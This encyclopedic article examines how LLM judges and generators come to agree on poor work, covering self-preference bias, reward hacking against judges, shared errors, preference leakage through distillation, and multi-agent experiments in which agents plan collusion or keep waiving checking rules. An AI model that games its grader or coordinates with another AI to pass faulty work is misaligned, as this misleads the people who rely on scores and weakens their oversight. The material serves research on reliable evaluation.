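# Generator–judge collusion in pipelines graded by language models

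## What is a pipeline graded by a language model, and in what sense can its parts collude?

Generator–judge collusion is a failure of automated grading in which the language model that produces a piece of work and the language model that scores it agree that the work is good when it is not. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers, code or prose in reply to a prompt. Developers now chain these models into pipelines in which a generator produces the work, a judge scores it, and software acts on the score, often before any person has read the work. The judge may be a model from a different company, a model related to the generator, or the same model under a different prompt. Most of the evidence concerns agreement that nobody planned, though a handful of experiments show something close to the plot that the word "collusion" suggests.

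### From output to decision

For example, a pipeline might send a medical question to the generator, which returns one or more answers. The pipeline then puts the question and answer into a second prompt with grading instructions and sends it to the judge. The judge returns text, usually a few lines of explanation and a number, and a script extracts the number.

That score can be used in several ways. It may determine which of several candidate answers the user sees, which ones enter a training set, or where a model ranks on a leaderboard. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) notes that two public rankings of chat models, Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval 2.0, rely on model judges. The score may also serve as a training signal for the generator, or a developer or another program may rewrite the generator's instructions in response to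 the score and run it again. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, similarly uses scores on separate criteria to improve an agent's skills. A wrong score on a leaderboard misinforms its readers, while one used in training affects everything the generator writes afterwards, because it changes the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

### How a judge scores

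The basic formats go back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). A judge can grade a single answer, say from 1 to 10, or compare two answers and name the better one. Comparison picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors (50 models make 1,225 pairs), and the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. They proposed asking the judge twice, once in each order, and counting a win only when both verdicts agreed.

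Many newer pipelines use a rubric, a list of separate criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, write the score as

s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K,

where v is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and the weights w add up to 1. Other rubrics allow penalties. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, attaches between −10 and +10 points to each criterion, adds up the points for all the criteria that the answer meets, divides by the sum of the positive points and cuts the result off at 0 and 1, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out. An answer that earns 15 of 20 possible points but also triggers a 6-point penalty therefore scores 0.45. The weights matter a good deal. Yang and colleagues give a case with equal weights in which an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats the correct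 one, because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

Any of these formats can be used with or without a reference answer. A reference-free judge, the default in *Autorubric*, sees only the question and the answer. Adding a reference can make a large difference. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. The failures fell to 6 when it was asked to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it was shown a solution it had written earlier without seeing the candidates. So the reference did not have to come from a better source. In at least one of these cases, GPT-4 could solve the problem alone but was misled by an answer it was grading. GPT-4 is an old model and the exact counts should not carry over to newer ones, but references still help in current systems. *QUEST* (2026),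 which describes the training of research agents on judged reports, uses a reference report to calibrate the scale. Without it, about half of the responses scored close to 1, which leaves a training algorithm little to distinguish them by.

Developers accept these weaknesses because human graders are slow and expensive, and no program can check an essay or a piece of advice against a key. Model judges also explain their verdicts and agree with people fairly well. Leaving out ties, Zheng and colleagues found 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts, compared with 81% among the experts themselves. The same paper named the main biases: position bias, verbosity bias (favoring longer answers) and self-enhancement bias (now more often called self-preference). Its data were too thin to establish the last. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still finds all three in judges that read images as well as text.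 *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that verbosity bias varies between model families, so a correction tuned to one developer's judge may fail on another's.

### Three senses of "collusion"

A judge can be biased without colluding. In economics and law, collusion generally means secretive cooperation that harms others, often in breach of a rule. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) broadens the term to cover any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because it may be hard to ascribe intent to the simpler ones. It also notes that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause, without explicit communication. In a graded pipeline, collusion harms whoever relies on the score. Three different things count as collusion under this broad definition.

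**Shared taste or shared error** requires no adaptation by either model, so a pipeline can have this problem from the start. Two models trained on similar text by similar methods may make the same mistakes, and the judge then passes an answer that it would have got wrong itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers without a reference, and separately measured the answering models' accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41%). Across all the judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This correlation does not show which shared beliefs or habits raised the scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)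 finds that models often make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture.

In **one-sided adaptation**, the generator changes in response to the judge's scores while the judge stays fixed. Training or repeated selection makes high-scoring outputs more frequent whatever the reason for their score, and some outputs score well only because the judge overrates them. Raising the score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better is usually called reward hacking. It can happen even if the generator has no representation of the judge and no intention to deceive it.

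**Coordination**, the sense closest to ordinary usage, means that both sides act so that bad work passes. It requires a link between them, such as a message channel or a shared history. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion as a subset of agents coordinating to steer the system away from its intended objective, and measures what agents say separately from what they do. Agents often planned in their messages to collude but then chose actions that were not collusive. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that pairs of agents checking each other's work kept waiving a checking rule after the rewards had stopped, yet rejected planted faulty work almost without exception once full logs were available to them. This looks more like a lax standard of evidence than a readiness to pass bad work.

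Most of the evidence on generators and judges concerns shared error and one-sided adaptation. Many of the papers never use the word "collusion" and write of affinity bias, overoptimisation or reward hacking instead. The differences between shared error, one-sided adaptation and collusion still matter in practice. Replacing the judge with a less similar one may help against a shared error, but a generator that continues to train will adapt to the new judge too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also observes that several proposals for supervising advanced AI rely on the systems involved not cooperating with each other.

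### How selection magnifies a small bias

Even a fixed generator and a fixed judge can produce a strong tilt once the pipeline starts choosing. The following illustration uses an invented judge. Suppose every answer has a quality and a style, two independent quantities that each follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Style stands for anything that earns marks without helping the user, such as a confident tone. The judge's score is

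score = quality + b × style,

so b measures the bias. Over all answers the style term averages zero, and somebody who compared the judge's average score with average quality would find nothing wrong.

Suppose the generator now writes 16 answers and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N selection. The highest of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77 on average, and the score has a standard deviation of √(1+b²), so the kept answer's score averages 1.77 × √(1+b²). Quality accounts for 1/(1+b²) of that score, and style accounts for the rest. The kept answer therefore gains an average of 1.77/√(1+b²) in quality and b times as much in style.

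| Bias b | Gain in quality | Gain in style | Gain in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 3.95 |

With b = 0.5, the pipeline still gets most of the available improvement in quality, but its answers sit 0.79 standard deviations further towards the favoured style than the generator's ordinary output. With b = 2, the judge's scores show the largest improvement in the table, although the quality the user receives improves the least. Raising the number of candidates from 16 to 100 increases the factor from 1.77 to 2.51, so the gains in quality and style grow in proportion and the balance between them stays the same.

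The rule for dividing the score comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which treats a judge's score as true reward plus independent noise. This model is crude, but it has held up surprisingly well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula for the achievable gain from a similar model, in which a system uses noisy feedback to choose among normally distributed draws. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments with real language models (R² between 97% and 99%).

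### The same pressure on a model's weights

Best-of-N selection leaves the generator as it was. Training does not.

In preference training, the judge picks the better of two outputs for each of many prompts, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make the winners more probable and the losers less. If the judge favors a style, the winners will have it more often than the losers, so the generator learns to use it more, even on prompts that no judge has scored.

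In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several outputs for the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the algorithm typically makes outputs that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The updated generator then writes the next group, so a trait that the judge slightly overrates can build up over hundreds of steps.

### The training judge and the held-out check

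The training judge's score can thus rise whether the work gets better or worse. To tell which is happening, researchers also score the same outputs with a separate check that played no part in choosing or rewarding them. If both scores rise, the generator is probably improving, but if only the training judge's score rises, the generator is exploiting the judge.

The design comes from Gao and colleagues. Human labels in the necessary numbers would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for people. (A reward model is a language model fitted with an output that gives a single number; it does a judge's job without writing a verdict.) This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller judges on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised generators against the small judges and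 rescored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and later fell, under best-of-N selection and under reinforcement learning alike. For best-of-N they fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from the generator's original distribution. Gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and everything spent on selection beyond that point does harm. They chose this form on data with up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller β and held out longer. The size of the generator made little difference to where the peak fell, though they tried only two sizes.

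Independent noise cannot explain the fall in quality, because in the best-of-16 illustration quality rises at every value of b, only more slowly when b is large. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs leaving the range in which the judge learned its cues. For example, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

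Recent studies have used the same design with different models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly follows it, using the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and training judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores. With judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the study found the same pattern as before, in which the training judge's scores rose and the gold judge's scores eventually fell.

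Studies check the judge in different ways. Where correct answers exist, researchers can compare the share of answers the judge accepts with the share that are correct. Elsewhere they use human raters or a reference judge, which is a stronger model or a panel kept out of training (the term is unrelated to "reference answer"). A reference judge also makes errors, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns against treating one as ground truth. Liu and colleagues found that some of their generators learned outputs that fooled the reference judge as well. Choosing judges from different providers does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three frontier judges from different providers made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

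## Does a judge favour its own writing?

When one model both writes the work and grades it, the generator and the judge share every habit and every gap in knowledge. Researchers therefore looked early for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than its quality warrants. Better-controlled experiments have since cut the alarming first estimates to a fraction of their original size, although some judges still show a real effect. These studies concern unplanned agreement, since in the standard design nobody tells the judge which answer is its own.

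### The early finding

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had three models summarise news articles and then judge summaries, including their own. The models tended to favour their own. The paper drew most attention for a result that Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, describe as a linear correlation between how well a model recognises its own text and how strongly it prefers that text. If recognition caused the preference, removing the names from the answers would not prevent it.

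The study had no human verdicts to compare with the models' verdicts, so Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. They measured each judge's bias as the rate at which it agreed with users when they preferred its own answer, minus the rate at which it agreed when they preferred the other one. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight judges, 0.520, because it agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they did not. Three of the eight had negative scores, so they underrated their own answers.

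The large gap of 0.520 comes from lopsided counts. Users preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons and the other answer in only 278. Individual votes are noisy. If users had voted the wrong way in one in ten of the comparisons where GPT-4's answer was better, those errors would account for most of the 278, and GPT-4 would have been right to favour its own answer in those cases.

### Votes that a judge has earned

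A strong model that judges accurately will often pick its own answers, because they are often better than its rivals'. On essays and chat, it is hard to tell this accuracy apart from bias. Chen and colleagues therefore used tasks where an answer key or a program can determine which answer is right: competition mathematics (the MATH500 benchmark), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. To separate deserved from harmful preference, the researchers looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

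Better generators voted for themselves more often, but they were also better judges. Correlations between task accuracy and judging accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across the three benchmarks. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own answer on these mathematics pairs, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time.

When the same model's answer was wrong and its rival's was right, it still chose its own in 86% of the mathematics cases and 73% of the knowledge cases. In such cases, larger and more accurate models generally chose their own answer more often than small models did.

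The two findings are compatible because a strong model makes few mistakes. In an invented example, a judge's own answer is the right one in 180 of 200 pairs. The judge votes for itself in 171 of those 180 and in 17 of the remaining 20. Then 91% of its votes for itself are correct, even though it votes for itself in 85% of the pairs where its answer is wrong. The 85% is based on only 20 pairs, so by itself it is a poor measure of how far off the judge's scores are overall.

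A simple decomposition puts both sides together:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognised merit.

Accuracy here is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer should win. Unearned credit is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer should lose, and unrecognised merit is how often it does not vote for its own answer when that answer should win. For example, a judge might have an accuracy of 0.6 and vote for its own answer 40% of the time when that answer should lose and 90% of the time when it should win. The unearned part is 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 and the unrecognised part is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. Subtracting the second from the first gives a bias of 0.10, which is the difference between the 70% of comparisons in which the judge votes for its own answer and the 60% that its answer should win.

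The formula can also give a high bias for a judge that has no preference for its own writing. A judge that picks winners by flipping a coin has a measured bias of 0.5 minus the share of comparisons its own answers deserve to win. If that share is 30%, its measured bias is 0.20, twice that of the judge in the example. Weak models that compete with strong ones will appear to favour their own writing for this reason alone.

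### Swapping in another model's mistake

A judge that could not solve a problem may also fail to see that an answer to it is wrong, whoever wrote the answer. To separate this from self-preference, researchers can take questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than the opposing one, replace only the judge's answer with an equally wrong one from a different model, and have the judge vote again. If the judge picks the replacement as often as it picked its own answer, the original votes reflected poor judgement. If it picked its own answer more often, only the difference counts as self-preference.

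In 2026 researchers reran a range of earlier experiments with this control, on 37,448 comparisons. On MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B had given its own wrong answers 30.6% of the vote, but it gave other models' wrong answers 5.1 percentage points more. Qwen2.5-72B had given its own wrong answers 54.1% and still favoured them by 20.0 points under the control. (The rerun averaged the judges' probabilities instead of counting final verdicts, so its raw rates are not directly comparable with the 86% above.)

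The total apparent bias in the rerun is the sum of the probabilities with which judges backed their own wrong answers. The control accounts for 89.6% of this total, because the judges backed strangers' wrong answers to that extent too. The remaining 10.4% is self-preference. Separately, 51% of the earlier findings stay statistically significant when compared with the control, though most of these are much smaller than before. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a review of the literature, also puts the share of findings that survive at about half.

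How much self-preference remains depends heavily on the task. In mathematics, two of eleven judges, both large Qwen models, still favoured themselves significantly. On MMLU, seven of eleven did, and the largest excess was 23.3 points, for Llama-3.3-70B. This is odd for a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key, and the judges may be responding to a style of argument they learned in training. Most judges also kept some self-preference on translation, truthfulness and general instructions.

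Judges showed no preference for their own writing on news summaries, the setting of the original finding. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own summaries 18 to 23 points less of the vote than they gave the substitutes. This result needs some caution because the experiment used human-written summaries as its ground truth, and the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, which may have written better ones. "Equally wrong" is also much harder to define for a paragraph of prose than for a sum. For the tasks with an answer key, the researchers repeated the analysis using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge, and reached broadly the same result.

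### A taste that models share

Another way to isolate authorship is to have several models judge one another's writing. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each described once by a person and once by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human and the model description, seeing each pair in both orders. All five chose the model-written product descriptions far more often than human judges did.

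Żatuchin went back to the public data, 21,828 valid choices, and asked whether each model had a special liking for its own descriptions. For every pairing of a generator i with a selector j, the re-analysis models the share of choices that went to the generator's text as

share = overall level + generator effect i + selector effect j + γ (only if i = j) + error.

The generator effect measures how attractive a model's text is to all selectors, and the selector effect measures how much a model favours machine-written text in general. With both accounted for, γ measures the own-model premium. In a complete five-by-five grid, γ equals the average of the five cells in which a model judges its own text minus the average of the other twenty.

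The pooled premium was +0.019, or about two percentage points. To test whether chance could produce this, Żatuchin relabelled which selector counted as "self" in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of the 120 labellings gave a premium at least as large, so p = 0.14. By subject, the premium was +0.013 for products, −0.010 for papers and +0.054 for films. The design had an 80% chance of detecting a true pooled premium of 0.034, so the null result makes a premium of 0.05 or more very unlikely but does not rule out one of 0.02.

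The preference the models shared was more than ten times as large. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Replacing GPT-4 as judge with any of the other four would have left nearly all of this preference in place.

The re-analysis also shows how a careless test can create a finding. A regression that treats every choice as a separate observation returns a highly significant own-model effect (z = 3.9). But the thousands of choices come from only five models, so they are not independent. The cells of the grid vary about four times as much as random sampling of choices would predict, partly because some judges have strong but unstable position biases. In one run, GPT-3.5 chose the second description nine times in ten.

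Those models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) are old, all released by 2024. Żatuchin also declares a business interest in a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and whether models share the same preferences matters to that business. Readers can recompute the figures from the public counts.

### Criteria that a program can check

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests more recent models on rubrics with yes-or-no criteria. Twelve models served as both generators and judges. The researchers chose criteria that a program can verify, such as "no commas" in the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, or a unit test that a piece of code must pass in LiveCodeBench. They then counted how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it. To measure self-preference,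 they divided this false-positive rate on the judge's own outputs by the average rate on outputs from unrelated models, so a value of 1 means no self-preference.

On IFEval, most of the ratios were a little above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it is based on 32 failed criteria, seven of which GPT-5 wrongly passed, and the confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. The ratios were larger on code, where there was far more data.

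| Judge (LiveCodeBench) | Own failed tests marked as passed | Others' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio | Extra points for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the difference between the two error rates, multiplied by the number of tests that the judge's own code failed and divided by all 5,685 tests. This is how many more percentage points wrongly passed tests add to the judge's own pass rate than they would add to another model's with the same failures. The judges rank quite differently on this measure than on the ratio. GPT-5 has by far the highest ratio, mainly because it almost never passes other models' faulty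 code, but it gains only about two points because its own code rarely fails. Llama 4 Maverick has an unremarkable ratio of 1.3 and gains more than seven points.

GPT-5's failures may be subtler than other models' and so harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues checked this in two ways. They grouped the outputs by how often all twelve judges had marked them correctly, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups that held most of its failures. They also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against gpt-oss-120b and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B, all with wide intervals. Difficulty therefore explains a good part of the factor of 20, but a substantial part remains unexplained. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b's own ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 among some of the hardest outputs.

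For the medical advice in HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. Relative to that vote, and after allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11, and Gemma 3 12B marked itself down by 2. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, and slightly stronger on criteria that deduct points than on those that award them. The vote probably hides some of the bias, because it included each judge's own family. When the researchers removed the judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

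### Pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove differences in quality when comparing answers to open-ended prompts. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts, and two benchmark judges, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the twenty models then judged such pairs, with the answers shown in both orders.

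The researchers measured a model's bias as the rate at which it chose its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline. The baseline was the rate at which the same model chose one arbitrarily designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a large open model from the Chinese company Meituan, favoured itself most. It chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured itself most, at 19.3% against 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three showed almost no bias. The quality of a model's own answers did not predict its bias.

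The spread is the most useful result here, because it contradicts the idea that self-preference is a general property of language models. The individual values are less trustworthy. The two benchmark judges differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, about twice the margin that defines "equal", so some of the pairs classified as equal were probably unequal. Three human experts agreed with the classification in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. The baseline corrects for how readily a judge commits to any answer at all, but not for answers that most judges would like. If LongCat writes in a style with wide appeal, some of its +0.307 is a generator effect in Żatuchin's model. Yang and colleagues also did not separate a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for text by related models.

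### Familiarity, recognition and uncertainty

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the preference, and each predicts something different about when it should disappear.

Wataoka and colleagues argue that familiarity explains self-preference. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each successive word of a text. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model. The researchers sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and found that most judges favoured the more familiar answer more strongly than people did. At a given difference, most judges treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same. If this explanation is right, self-preference is a side effect of familiarity and should disappear when perplexity is held constant. However, the analysis could not include GPT-4, the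 judge with the largest bias in the paper, because its perplexities were not available. The other judges were small models from 2023, with a few Llama models added later.

Pombal and colleagues repeated the test with nine newer open models. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on code and 1.03 on medical advice, but 0.94 on IFEval. Controlling for familiarity this way therefore does not remove the effect on code. The comparison is coarse, however, because a judge's own outputs may well be the most familiar within that quarter.

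Self-recognition fits the code results better. Pombal and colleagues asked the same nine judges whether each output was their own. The ratio was 1.88 for code that a judge correctly claimed and 0.72 for its own code that it failed to claim. On IFEval the corresponding figures barely differed, at 1.16 and 1.09. Even the result on code is a correlation, and a model may claim code as its own because it already thinks the code is right. According to Żatuchin's review, two earlier studies found no consistent ability to recognise one's own text across ten models. The review also reports an experiment by Chae and colleagues (2026), *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, in which merely labelling a text as the judge's own shifted the scores. Beliefs about authorship can evidently matter when somebody supplies them, but it is less clear whether judges form such beliefs unprompted.

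The third explanation is uncertainty, which can produce apparent bias even if the judge neither finds its own writing familiar nor recognises it. A judge has little basis for choosing on items it could not solve, so its votes scatter. Some of them go to its own wrong answer, and a study that looks only at those items will count them as bias. The answer-swapping experiments support this account for most of the raw effect. On items the judge had got wrong, its vote was split about as evenly when it read its own answer as when it read another model's, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. Uncertainty cannot explain the part of the effect that remains after the swap, because a judge that is merely unsure should treat both wrong answers alike.

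The remainder may come from errors that a model makes both when it writes and when it grades. A model that misreads a programming problem when it writes the solution is likely to misread it again when it grades. Its own faulty code then matches its misreading, while another model's faulty code, which fails for a different reason, looks wrong. This would produce a high ratio even on tests that both models fail, and even if the judge did not recognise its own style. None of these studies tests the idea directly, but results from an older experiment are consistent with it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave models a question with one retrieved passage and one passage that a model had written. Żatuchin applied the same analysis to their results and found an own-model premium of 0.148, almost eight times the pooled figure for descriptions of products, papers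 and films. A passage that a model writes in reply to a question contains the model's own answer, so a preference for its own writing is also a preference for its own answer. The premium nearly disappeared for product descriptions, where everyone worked from the same facts.

### Attempts to reduce it

If self-preference came mainly from hasty judgement, letting the judge reason before its verdict should reduce it. Chen and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning, and that models trained to reason at length backed them least often. Later results are less encouraging. With the answer-swapping control, reasoning lowered the excess for some judges and raised it for others. Qwen2.5-14B went from slightly disfavouring its own wrong mathematics answers to favouring them by 18 points. Pombal and colleagues varied how much reasoning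 GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on IFEval. Claude's accuracy rose from 84% at the default setting to 92% at each of the other three, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

These findings can all be true because they rest on different measures. Chen and colleagues counted accepted errors, and a judge that reasons well accepts fewer of them. The other two measures compare how a judge treats its own errors with how it treats others' errors. A judge can improve much more on others' work than on its own, in which case its ratio rises while its total number of mistakes falls. The extra reasoning is probably still worth having, but it can't be relied on to make the judge impartial.

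Yang and colleagues had the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority of the five choices deciding the verdict. The idea is that a single familiar stylistic cue is less likely to decide all five choices. They tested this on four models with a strong bias and report that the bias fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and by an average of less than 20% for the other three. The judges reportedly remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. The method needs only a new prompt, although each judgement costs more to run. Four models chosen for their high bias scores are weak evidence for recommending it generally. Models selected for extreme scores also tend to score lower when measured again, even if nothing has changed.

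Pooling several judges had a larger effect in the one case where the ratio was extreme. Pombal and colleagues report that a majority vote of five model families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.2 to 4.2. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so the other judges must have passed many of the same failures.

### The size of the effect

The controlled studies suggest that a typical judge favours or penalises its own writing by a few percentage points, and some judges by around ten. When judges chose between descriptions of the same facts, the pooled preference for their own was about two points and very probably less than five. On code, self-preference added about two points to the pass rates of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and seven to that of Llama 4 Maverick. On medical advice, the twelve judges ranged from 2 points against themselves to 11 in their own favour. Guey and Bougault (2026),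 a study included in Żatuchin's review, found no self-preference in four model families when a program decided which revisions were valid, but its design could have missed an effect of up to 13 points.

Larger numbers nearly always come from a selected set of cases. An excess of 20 points on questions that the judge got wrong becomes 4 points overall if the judge's answer should lose one comparison in five. The +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat comes from near-ties, where a small preference can decide many votes and a wrong choice reduces quality least. A bias of a few points can still reorder a leaderboard if the best models have similar scores, and repeated selection can amplify a small bias.

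Two of the newest judges in these experiments gave different results. GPT-5 favoured itself on code and medical advice, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself on code but voted against itself on everyday prompts. A figure measured on one judge and one task is therefore a poor guide to another judge or task. The five older models in the product experiment shared a preference far larger than any of these effects, with a gap of 41 to 59 points between models and people on GPT-4's descriptions.

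## What changes when generator and judge share training lineage?

All five models in the product experiment favored GPT-4's writing, and shared training may be part of the reason. Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by an existing model, the teacher, a practice known as distillation. If the student later works as a generator and its teacher (or a relative of the teacher) works as the judge, the student's output shares some of the judge's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave the resulting score inflation its name. This inflation can occur without anyone planning it, even if the judge never scores its own output. Related models may also share false beliefs, a separate problem that correcting a judge's stylistic preferences does not fix.

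### How a judge's taste reaches a student

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways teacher and judge can be related. They may be the same model. One may have inherited from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other's weights or trained it on the other's output. Or they may belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do, and share an architecture and most of their training text.

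Suppose a developer uses GPT-4o to write 30,000 answers for training a small model. The answers contain GPT-4o's knowledge, but also its tone, layout and usual openings and closings. Training makes the small model more likely to reproduce both the content and the style. A habit that recurs in thousands of answers is probably easier for it to learn than a fact that occurs in one. The small model then uses the same style to answer new questions. If GPT-4o favours its own style when it compares these answers with another model's, it will rate them higher than their content warrants.

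A student model can pick up its teacher's value preferences as well as its style. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained three small students on a teacher's answers to ordinary task questions, 5,000 from each dataset. The students adopted the teacher's preferences in every combination tested, although the training data contained no opinion questions. The study did not look at judging, but it suggests that choosing neutral topics is not enough to keep a teacher's preferences out of a student.

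### The leakage score

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions, to avoid traces of earlier distillation. The three teacher models then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

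Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, and let AVG(i, j) be the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The preference leakage score for a pair of teachers is

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)].

For the Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above their average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The two excesses average 18.4%.

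When the two win rates add up to 100%, as here, the formula simplifies to D / [4A(1 − A)], where D is the gap between the judges' win rates for one student and A is their average. For evenly matched students, the score therefore roughly equals the gap in percentage points. For students matched 80 to 20, the same gap gives a score more than 1.5 times as large.

| Student | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
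|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | −0.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.9% | 1.7% | 21.9% |

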